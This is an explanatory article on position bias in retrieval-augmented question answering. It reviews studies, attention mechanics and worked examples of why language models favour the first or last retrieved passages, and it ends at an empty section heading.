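# Why language models answer from the first or last retrieved passage: positional attention bias and its causes

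## What does it mean for position to decide which passage a model answers from?

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search engine fetches passages that seem relevant to the user's question, the system pastes them into the prompt one after another, and a language model writes an answer from them. The order of the passages often changes the answer, though it shouldn't, because the facts are the same in any order. Researchers call this effect position bias.

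Take a prompt that lists five documents and then asks who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics:

1. a biography of Maria Goeppert Mayer, who shared the physics prize in 1963
2. a biography of Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who shared it in 1983
3. a history of the prize, with Wilhelm Röntgen as the winner in 1901
4. a biography of Ernest Lawrence, the winner in 1939
5. a biography of Albert Einstein, who received the 1921 prize

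Document 3 is the gold document, which contains the correct answer. The others are distractors, which look relevant but do not contain it. If the model answers "Maria Goeppert Mayer", a name from document 1, that alone does not make this a case of position bias.

### Relevance, memory and place

Document 1 may simply look like a better match for the question. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this pull with only one passage in the prompt, so order could not affect the result. They showed a model the question and a single irrelevant passage, told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer, and took one minus the probability of that output as the passage's distracting effect. This score predicts how much a passage lowers accuracy when it appears beside the gold document. Averaged over both orders of the two passages, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B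 fell from 80.6% to 73.9% with a passage scoring above 0.8, while a passage scoring below 0.2 lowered it by half a point. In one of their cases, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage points to *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a distractor mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls the connection a misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on Llama 2 and MPT models, likewise reports that a single related document without the answer sharply reduced accuracy, while unrelated documents did no such harm in at least one arrangement of the prompt.

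The model may also have ignored the documents. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) separates parametric knowledge, which a model learned in training, from contextual knowledge, which it sees in the prompt. If training had tied the question firmly enough to Goeppert Mayer, the model would name her without any documents, and her presence in document 1 would be a coincidence. A quick check is to remove the documents. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) uses a stricter check, which replaces the answer in the passage with a different name and records which of the two the model gives. The resulting memorization ratio, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines it, is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. Memory can hide position bias as well as mimic it,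 since a model that learned about Röntgen in training may answer correctly whatever the order of the documents.

The model might instead have named whoever document 1 was about. If Einstein's biography came first, it would answer "Einstein." Only this last case is position bias as meant here.

In an ordinary RAG system, the effects of relevance and position are hard to separate, because the system usually lists passages in the order the search engine ranked them. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distract more than those further down, and that adding a second, more careful ranking step makes the top ones even more distracting. The strongest distractor therefore already tends to come first.

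Shuffling the documents shows whether a model's wrong answers are caused by a document's text or its position. The test keeps the question and the documents the same, changes only their order, and records over many questions which document each wrong answer came from. If the errors follow Goeppert Mayer's biography wherever it is placed, the cause is its text or the model's memory. If they come from whichever document is first, the cause is position.

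Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest version of this test so far in *Lost at the End*, using models that read an image along with ten text passages. They kept the gold document in the last slot and arranged the nine distractors by search rank, in reverse rank, or at random. They then counted the wrong answers whose wording appeared in a distractor and not in the gold document. In the reversed order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 73 of 190 such answers from the least similar distractor, which was now first, and 7 from the most similar, which was now last of the nine. Across the reversed and random orders together, wrong answers came from the first slot at 3.8 times the chance rate of one in nine, and from the top-ranked distractor at almost exactly the chance rate. Results were similar on a second set of questions, and removing the image did not shrink the first slot's advantage in any of the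 three combinations of model and question set on which they tried it. Position therefore makes a passage more likely to be copied but does not determine every case, since more than half of the copied errors in the reordered prompts came from slots other than the first.

The test can also give the opposite result. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to the output. Every model relied more on the first documents when they were in ranked order, but the contributions evened out after shuffling. This is the pattern to expect if the models favored documents for their content, or for how the prompt described that content. The prompts described the documents as ranked, which was a reason to rely more on the first ones.

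### How a document's words reach the answer

A document's position can affect the answer only through the mechanism that carries information from the document to the answer. These models are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A stack of layers, often several dozen, revises the hidden states one layer at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The model can get "Goeppert" from document 1 only if information from document 1 has reached that final hidden state.

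Attention does the carrying. Every layer contains a number of attention heads working side by side. From each hidden state a head computes three vectors, using three matrices that the model learned in training. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this token, the key encodes what sort of information the token has to offer, and the value is the content that the head will copy. To decide how much token *i* should take from token *j*, the head multiplies the query of the one with the key of the other:

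attention logit: s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights:

attention weight: a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, l), summed over every token l that i may attend to

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head's output at token *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

A causal mask restricts the tokens that *i* can attend to. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* explains that the mask lets words attend only to those before them (and, in practice, to themselves). In the Nobel prompt, the tokens of document 3 can take in information from document 1, but not the reverse. Because the question comes at the end, none of the documents can take in information from it.

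A residual connection adds each layer's output to the existing hidden state (new state = old state + output), so a token can keep information from earlier layers. This lets information reach the final token indirectly. For example, a token in document 4 can pick up information from document 1 in an early layer, and the final token can then get it from that token in a later layer.

The last part is positional encoding, which gives a head information about token positions. The logit above depends only on the contents of two tokens, so without positional encoding, only the mask would let a head distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Many current models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their product changes with the distance between the tokens. ALiBi instead subtracts from the logit a penalty that grows with distance. Both act on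 tokens rather than documents, so any advantage they give a whole document is a side effect.

### A small constant and a large effect

Softmax exponentiates attention logits, so a modest positional advantage can outweigh a real difference in relevance. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of three documents is a single token, and one head attends to them from the final position. Document 2 is the gold document and has the highest logit based on content alone. Document 1 then gets an extra 0.8 added to its logit only because it comes first.

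| | Logit from content | Weight | Logit with 0.8 added to document 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 (distractor) | 2.0 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 0.52 |
| Document 2 (gold) | 2.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| Document 3 (distractor) | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The gold document's logit is still 2.5, but its weight falls because the weights must sum to 1. The ratio of document 1's weight to document 2's is exp(s₁ − s₂). Adding a constant b to the first logit multiplies that ratio by exp(b), about 2.2 here, whatever the documents contain. The order flips when b exceeds the difference in relevance, which is 0.5 in this case, so a gold document with a large enough lead in relevance would keep the higher weight.

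Positional attention bias is the part of a document's attention that depends on its place in the prompt rather than its content. Whether the first and last documents actually get extra attention because of their position has to be measured. The toy case is also simplified. A real document has about a hundred tokens, a model has hundreds of heads, and later layers can amplify or discard whatever one head has copied, so more attention to document 1 does not by itself produce the answer "Goeppert Mayer".

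### Lost in the middle

Most work on the subject goes back to Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, and built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 documents with exactly one gold document among them. (The Nobel question is their printed example.) The distractors were the Wikipedia passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. The experimenters moved the gold document from slot to slot and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The models were those of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 among the closed ones and MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B among the open ones. With 20 documents, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

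| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | Gold 5th | Gold 10th | Gold 15th | Gold 20th | Gold document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

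GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy formed a U-shaped curve, highest when the gold document came first (primacy), lower when it came last (recency), and lowest in between. With the gold document in tenth place, the model did worse than with no documents at all, so the added text must have stopped it from giving some answers it could have given from memory. The other models fit the U less well than the paper's reputation suggests. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across positions, and LongChat-13B showed strong primacy but hardly any recovery at the end. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, covered in the paper's appendix, favoured only the end.

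Two of the paper's checks bear on the causes set out above. In one, the experimenters shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. Accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve, but it dropped slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly elsewhere, so the ranked order had contributed a little to primacy. In the other, the model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one, a task in which memorized facts and plausible distractors matter little. With 300 pairs, one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. Position alone can therefore lower a model's accuracy sharply, but it did not do so for every model even in 2023. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) still examines the effect in multi-document prompts, but reports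 low position bias for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

### Accuracy by position and the source of wrong answers

The U-shaped curve shows how often the model answers correctly for each position of the gold document, but not where its wrong answers come from. When accuracy falls with the gold document in the middle, the model may be copying from document 1 or document 20, answering from memory, or declining to answer, and each of these lowers accuracy by the same amount.

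Most studies report only accuracy, a limitation that Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) criticize in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* They also varied the position of the distractor and measured its distracting effect, the probability that the model answers when it should abstain. When the other passages were weakly distracting, a strong distractor at the beginning or end of the prompt had a distracting effect of 36 to 44% on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 28 to 34% in the middle. The positions that increase a gold document's influence therefore also increase a misleading document's influence. However, the distracting effect only approximates a measure of which passage an error came from.

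*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) tried to identify which document a model's response drew on. It collected wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, to prompts with the gold document tenth of twenty, and compared the wording of each response with each document using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. The responses resembled the first document most, even after the documents were shuffled at random. Word overlap is a rough measure, though, when all twenty documents concern the same topic. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of conflicting sources, where no single document is gold. It instead computed how much each source raised the likelihood of the text the model had written. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first source accounted for 69% of the total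 on one type of conflict, with about three sources per prompt on average, and random reordering did not remove its dominance.

Liu, Gu and colleagues measured accuracy and copying from distractors on the same prompts. As the gold document moved from first to last of ten, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 45.2% to 28.6%. The share of its errors that matched a distractor and not the gold document rose from 30.1% to 56.5%, or from about 80 wrong answers to about 200. Total errors rose by only 82, so copying from distractors increased by more than total errors did, and other kinds of error became less common. Moving the gold document out of the first slot takes the answer out of the favoured place and puts a distractor there.

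## How strongly do current models favour the first and last documents?

In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the gold document moved from first to tenth place among twenty. Most newer models lose only a few points in a similar test, but the loss can still be large when the distractors closely resemble the gold document.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* covers the widest range of models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The questions come from MLQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in several languages. Each prompt contains 20 documents, with the gold document at position 0, 4, 9, 14 or 19 (counting from zero, so 0 is first and 19 is last). There are 500 questions per language, so each model answered 2,500 prompts in each. The paper plots accuracy at every position but tabulates only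 the gap between a model's best and worst positions, in percentage points:

| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
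| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the plotted curves are still U-shaped, but shallow. The paper reports less bias in larger models, which holds from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but is much less clear above that. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but the same average gap.

The smallest gaps may be due to chance, because the best of five scores will exceed the worst even in a model with no position bias. If moving the gold document between two positions changed the outcome on 5 to 10% of questions by chance, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 1.6 to 2.3 points over 500 questions. GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English is within that range, while DeepSeek-V4's 6.2-point gap in Arabic is well above it.

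Having the two DeepSeek models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering flattened their curves further. The researchers looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 got right at more positions with reasoning than without. Most of the errors that reasoning fixed were in choosing between documents. In 38% of the questions, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The rest had no clear explanation.

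The same models behave differently on multiple-choice questions, where they tend to score much higher when the correct answer is the first option than when it is any other. Given five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was option B than when it was option A. When the worked examples included step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 5.5 points. Options also carry letters, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first position.

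### Distractors that resemble the gold document

The 20-document test is fairly easy because its distractors are random passages from the same dataset, so few of them can have looked like plausible sources for the answer.

Hutter, Rau and colleagues, in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025), compared random distractors with hard ones, which a keyword search returned for the question but which did not contain the answer. They used prompts of five or ten documents and put the gold document in every position. The models are older, but the comparison is useful because the questions and the models stayed the same while the distractors changed. With five documents and questions from Natural Questions (the same Google questions that *Lost in the Middle* used), moving the gold document from first to last changed the score as follows:

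| Model | Random distractors | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.16% | −12.45% |
| Solar 10.7B | −1.34% | −2.72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1.95% | +6.81% |

Llama 2 and Solar favoured passages near the start and Mixtral those near the end, with both random and hard distractors. The bias was stronger with hard distractors, as the softmax example would lead us to expect, because a random passage is rarely close enough in relevance to the correct one for a positional advantage to reverse their order. The small TinyLlama model was an exception, with a strong bias even among random passages.

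The favoured positions were less consistent across question sets. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 did best with the gold document in the second, third or fourth of five places, the reverse of the "lost in the middle" pattern. Position also mattered less with ten documents than with five, so the bias did not simply grow with the length of the list.

Liu, Gu and colleagues found the largest gaps in recent models, in tests where the other nine places held passages that a strong search system had ranked in its top 50 for the question. Across three vision-language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the gold document first than with it last. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, accuracy did not recover at the end, even with twenty passages. The gap was somewhat smaller in a larger model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 47.8% with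 the gold document first, 40.5% in the middle and 37.3% last, compared with 40.7%, 26.6% and 26.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

A second gold passage did not make up for a poor position. On 240 questions that had two gold passages each, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50.8% right with one gold passage in first place, but only 41.7% with both in fifth and tenth place. On a text-only sample of the *Lost in the Middle* questions, the same three models favoured the first document over the last by only 5 to 7 points, so the gap of 16 to 26 points is not a fixed property of these models either.

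None of these experiments with hard distractors used a model as large as DeepSeek-V4, so the small gaps in the first table may not hold for real search engine results.

### Why average accuracy can hide the bias

Real search results often contain strong distractors. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, the published version of the preprint discussed earlier, counted passages with a distracting effect above 0.8. At least one such passage appeared in the top ten for 50.5% of queries with plain keyword search and 62.8% with a neural search system. Adding a second ranking step to the neural system raised the share to 65.5%. Strong distractors also tend to appear near the top of the ranking, where the gold documents are.

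The researchers then tried to exploit position bias by measuring which positions each model used best and putting the top-ranked passages there. For Qwen 2.5 7B with five passages, this gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for random order, 71.3% for reverse rank order and 68.5% for rank order. None of the other orders differed significantly from random order, and the results were similar for three Llama models. The one exception was a run with ten passages and no second ranking step, where the tailored order gained about two points over random order.

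It would be easy to conclude that position hardly matters in practice, but a short calculation shows why that does not follow. Suppose there are 100 questions, and each prompt contains one gold document and one strong distractor. On 80 questions the content settles the answer. On the other 20, the model answers from whichever of the two comes first. If the search engine ranks the gold document above the distractor in 11 of those 20 cases, the model gets 11 right in ranked order and 9 right in reverse order. Accuracy falls by 2 points, yet reversing the order has changed all 20 answers. In general, if position decides a share g of the answers, and the gold document has the better place in a share p of those cases, then:

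accuracy lost by reversing the order = g × (2p − 1)

When p is one half, accuracy stays the same however large g is.

In controlled tests, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 76.7% with the gold document fifth and a strong distractor third, but 71.6% when the two were swapped. This difference would cancel out in a system that produced both arrangements equally often. Its accuracy would average about 74%, and reversing every prompt would not change that.

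Cuconasu and colleagues give an example of an answer that depends on the order of the passages. The question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the expected answer was 2002. A passage with that answer was second. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games was fifth, but 2002 when the same passage was third.

Their cancellation explanation for the flat averages is plausible, but they report only average accuracy, not how many individual answers changed with the order. Another possible explanation is that the share g is small. Some search results contain several gold documents and others contain none, and in both cases order has less effect on accuracy. Even in the controlled test with weak distractors and five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged only from 79.0% to 82.7%.

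Models can also answer from memory, which can make their average accuracy vary less with the position of the gold document. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with no documents. For the smaller models, position mattered more on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. The Llama models' accuracy varied less with position than Qwen 2.5 7B's, and the researchers suggest that memory and training against the lost-in-the-middle effect may both be responsible.

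### Longer prompts and different layouts

All the prompts so far have been short for a modern model. A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and twenty documents of a hundred tokens each fill less than 2% of a 128,000-token window.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured prompt length as a share of the window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a short relevant text, such as a statement that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha younger than Julie, at the beginning, middle or end of a mass of irrelevant text. One question asked about a stated fact, and another asked for a conclusion that combined several facts. The researchers defined the two biases by subtraction:

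primacy = accuracy with the text first − accuracy with it in the middle

recency = accuracy with the text last − accuracy with it in the middle

Primacy and recency were both positive when the input filled up to about half of the context window, giving a U-shaped curve. With longer inputs, primacy dropped steeply while recency held steady. For questions about stated facts, primacy fell below zero, meaning that models did worse with the relevant text at the beginning than in the middle. When the window was full, models did best with the text at the end, less well with it in the middle and worst with it at the beginning. This pattern was clearest in Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. A smaller test with Wikipedia pages, on questions that models could not answer from memory, showed the same trend.

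Half of the context window is about 4,000 tokens for Llama-3-70B and 64,000 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the change does not occur at a fixed number of tokens. The distance between tokens would not easily explain this on its own. However, the shortest prompts in the study filled 6% of the window, so for the models with the largest windows, the study does not cover an ordinary prompt of ten or twenty documents.

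Correlations in the study also suggest that position affects how well models find information more than how well they reason with it afterwards. Qwen-2.5-32B got 82% of the reasoning questions right when it had correctly answered the matching question about the stated fact, and 38% when it had not. When the model had found the fact, its accuracy on the reasoning questions varied much less with position.

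The prompt template can also affect how strongly a model favours the first document. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) moved the gold document through ten positions while keeping the same nine distractors. The transformer it tested, Pythia-2.8B, had a primacy effect of 5.2 points and a recency effect of 7.5. On a subset of 200 questions, a different template reduced the primacy effect from 7.0 points to 0.5. That template changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

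Behera and colleagues also tested two state-space models, which read the prompt in order and keep a fixed-size summary of it instead of attending to earlier tokens. These models had a recency of 7.7 and 10.5 points but no primacy. Attention may therefore cause the preference for early documents, but the models also differed from Pythia in depth and in how they handle position. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models with the same training data, one of which had some attention layers. Primacy was 2.7 points with those layers and 0.8 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Behera and colleagues call all of these results exploratory. In a further test, the recency of a state-space model fell from 7.0 points to 1.0 when the question came before the documents instead of after them. At least in that model, the advantage of the last document depends heavily on where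 the question is.

### Which patterns need explaining

No single curve fits all of these results. They fall into four groups:

| Favoured position | Models and conditions |
|---|---|
| Early | Qwen2.5-VL (3B to 32B) and InternVL3-8B with hard distractors; Llama 2 7B with hard distractors on Natural Questions |
| Late | Mixtral 8x7B with hard distractors; the state-space models; the six models of Veseli and colleagues near a full window |
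| Both | Most models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, though weakly; Qwen 2.5 7B with weak distractors; Pythia-2.8B; the six models of Veseli and colleagues below half of the window |
| Neither, or almost neither | GPT-5.2 in English; the DeepSeek models with reasoning; Llama 2, Solar and Mixtral with random distractors |

Llama 2's preference for the middle on HotpotQA does not fit any of the rows.

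The transformers in the table all use a causal mask, but they differ in which end they favour. If the mask pushes them all in the same direction, something else, such as positional encoding or training, must be able to outweigh it. An explanation of primacy must also allow for the effect disappearing in the same model when the window fills up or the template changes. Recency is harder to attribute to attention alone, since models without attention show it too.

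## Do the first and last documents receive more attention whatever they say?

In the open models that researchers have measured, documents at the beginning and end of the list usually receive more attention than those in the middle, even when the documents are shuffled. It is less certain that this extra attention makes a model answer from them, because attention weights are an imperfect guide to how much a token affects the output.

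### Attention and wrong answers in Vicuna-7B

An attention weight connects two tokens, so measuring the attention to a whole document takes a further calculation. Hsieh and colleagues started from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. They averaged the weights from that token to the N tokens of document k:

attention to document k = (1/N) × Σ a(last, j), summed over the tokens j of document k

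The result is then averaged over all heads and layers. Dividing by N, the number of tokens in the document, keeps a long document from scoring higher just because of its length. A 100-token document that scores 0.0005 receives 5% of the attention on average.

They applied this measure to the prompts that Vicuna-7B answered wrongly in the experiment described earlier, with the gold document tenth of twenty. The question came both before and after the documents, so document 1's score excludes the first token of the prompt, which often takes a large share of attention whatever it is.

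Attention was high for the first and last documents and low for those in between. This U-shaped pattern remained after the researchers shuffled the documents, so it came from position, not content.

Content also mattered. The tenth position received notably more attention when it held the gold document than when it held a random one, so the model gave the gold document extra attention even on questions it answered incorrectly. Averaging over only these questions may exaggerate the positional bias, however, because it excludes every prompt on which the model found the answer in the middle.

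Hsieh and colleagues also compared attention with the likely source of each wrong answer. For each question, they split the documents into halves that received more and less attention, then checked which half contained the document whose wording most resembled the response. It was the half that received more attention in 526 of 712 cases (74%).

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because document 1 tends to rank first on both measures. Suppose document 1 is always in the more-attended half, and the model copies from it on half of the questions for reasons unrelated to attention. On the other questions, the model copies at random from the remaining 19 documents, 9 of which are in the more-attended half. The two measures would then agree in 0.5 + 0.5 × 9/19 of cases, which is also 74%. A better test would hold position fixed and measure whether the model copies from document 1 more often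 when that document gets more attention than usual.

### What happens without document boundaries

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, took similar measurements in ten open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families. They measured attention from all the tokens of the question, not just the last token of the prompt. They report the same U-shaped curve in all ten models and call it the attention basin.

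The curve also stabilized quickly, after at most about 400 prompts, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B it matched the final shape from the start. Since adding more prompts barely changed the curve, its shape cannot depend much on what particular documents contain.

The researchers then took 20 shuffled documents and removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together into a single block of text. The U-shaped curve disappeared. If tokens near the start and end of the prompt got extra attention because of their position alone, the curve should have remained, since most of the words were still in roughly the same places. Yi and colleagues conclude that the models detect a set of separate documents and give more attention to those at its start and end.

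The test changed the labels, punctuation and capitals together, so it does not show which matters most. The result fits with Behera and colleagues' finding that a different prompt template nearly removed primacy in Pythia-2.8B. It also shows that neither the causal mask nor positional encoding can produce the curve by itself in these models, because both work the same way with or without document labels.

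### Early and middle layers

An average over all layers may combine very different patterns. Yi and colleagues argue that position matters most in the early layers. They write the expected attention at position p in layer l as the sum of a positional part and a part that depends on content:

attention(p, l) = f(p) + ε(p, l)

They then divide the variance of the content part by the variance of the position part. A ratio below 1 means that position accounts for more of the variation than content does. They derive a ratio below 1 for the early layers and above 1 for the later ones, but only because they assume that the variance of the content part increases with depth.

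Their experimental evidence is indirect. They used the attention in one layer at a time to decide where to put the most important of five documents, and accuracy was highest when they used the earliest layers. This suggests that attention in the early layers is a good guide to a model's positional bias, but the experiment did not measure how much of each layer's attention is due to position.

Hutter and colleagues found that the first layer attended only to the most recent document, not in a U-shaped pattern, in every model and with every kind of distractor they examined. They measured attention from the tokens of the answer instead of the question, which may explain why they saw no U. They left this layer out and focused on the middle one, where earlier work had found the clearest separation between gold documents and distractors.

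The analysis covered TinyLlama and Llama 2 7B, with 600 examples for each test, and compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. When TinyLlama answered correctly among random distractors, it usually attended most to the gold document, wherever that document was placed, but when it answered wrongly, it usually attended most to the first document. We would expect this pattern if attention to the first document caused the errors.

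Two of their other results fit that explanation less well:

- With hard distractors, TinyLlama also gave a lot of attention to the last document, regardless of where the gold document was. Its accuracy showed only primacy, so the extra attention at the end brought no matching gain.
- With random distractors, Llama 2 gave the gold document the most attention in all five places, and its attention looked the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Attending to the right document was not enough to get the right answer.

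Hutter and colleagues averaged attention over every token the model generated, so some of the attention they measured may result from the choice of answer instead of causing it. For example, once a model has written "Maria", it may attend to document 1 to finish the name. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attention only before the first word of the answer.

### Moving the key documents to well-attended places

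If attention determines which documents a model uses, accuracy should rise when the useful documents are where attention is highest. Yi and colleagues first tested this with questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two "gold" documents. They added one irrelevant document and tried all six orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the gold documents received the most attention than in those where the irrelevant one did. In some cases it was higher than with the gold documents alone.

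They then built a method around the idea. For each model, they measured the attention that each place receives in the earliest layer, and put the most relevant retrieved document in the place with the most attention, the second most relevant in the next, and so on. With five documents per question, average accuracy over the ten models was as follows:

| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
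|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Most relevant at the two ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Matched to each model's attention | 44.72% | 34.72% |

The matched order scored about two points higher than random order on both question sets. It beat putting the most relevant document last by 1.2 points on HotpotQA and by 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where two of the ten models did better with the most relevant document last. Cuconasu and colleagues placed passages according to each model's accuracy at each position and mostly found no significant gain over random order.

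In an example from Yi and colleagues, the matched order and the "two ends" order put the same documents first, fourth and last. They differ only in swapping the two least relevant documents, neither of which helps to answer the question. For a model with that attention curve, any advantage of the matched order would have to come from how those two documents are ordered, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

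The same experiments show roughly how much position matters compared with content. In random order, the gold documents had an average attention score of 0.0222 and the irrelevant ones 0.0058, a ratio of nearly four to one. Matching the order to the model's attention raised the gold documents' score to 0.0236 and lowered the irrelevant documents' score to 0.0050. The models could evidently tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and changing the order had a fairly small additional effect. Hard distractors would probably narrow the gap and increase the influence of position.

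Even a large gain in accuracy would not establish the cause, because moving a document changes more than its attention score. When a document is last, the model's representation of it can include information from all the others, it is closer to the question, and it has different text next to it. Any of these differences could help the model use the document.

### Why a large weight may have little effect

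Yi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that more attention to the correct document raises the probability of the correct answer. If P is that probability and A is the document's average attention over the layers, they derive:

rate of change of P with A = P(1 − P) × κ

where κ depends on the document's value vectors, which carry the content that the heads copy. The proof takes κ to be positive. It also treats the documents as unrelated to one another and leaves out any information that passes between them. Neither simplification suits a prompt full of distractors on the same topic. The formula also shows the weak point of attention as evidence, since if κ is close to zero, more attention changes almost nothing.

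*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a partial remedy, which is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. A heavily attended token with a short value vector then gets a low score. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take the direction of the vector into account:

contribution of token j = a(i, j) × (length of v(j) / length of o(i)) × cos(o(i), v(j))

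where v(j) is the token's value vector and o(i) is the head's output, the weighted sum of all the value vectors. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all the tokens sum to 1.

The simplified example from the first section shows the difference this can make. Document 1 has 0.52 of the attention thanks to its positional advantage. The value vectors below are again invented and have only two numbers each:

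| | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 (distractor) | 0.52 | (1, 0) | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Document 2 (gold) | 0.39 | (0, 3) | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Document 3 (distractor) | 0.09 | (1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Document 1 receives the most attention, but most of the output comes from document 2.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, while attention combined with direction accounted for 83%. Attention to a document is therefore informative, but it leaves more than half of the variation between tokens unexplained.

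They also tested each measure by using it to rank the tokens, removing the highest-ranked ones by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the text. The better the measure, the more damage this should do. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention did worst, attention multiplied by length did better, and the full contribution did best. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage, put the measures in the same order.

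Cunningham and Muça Cirone used texts of at most 512 tokens in these tests and did not compare documents by position, so their results do not show that the U-shaped curve is misleading. Averaging over a hundred tokens evens out many of the differences between value vectors. The curve would therefore mislead only if the vectors in the first and last documents were consistently shorter than those in the middle, or pointed in less useful directions.

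### What an average over heads can hide

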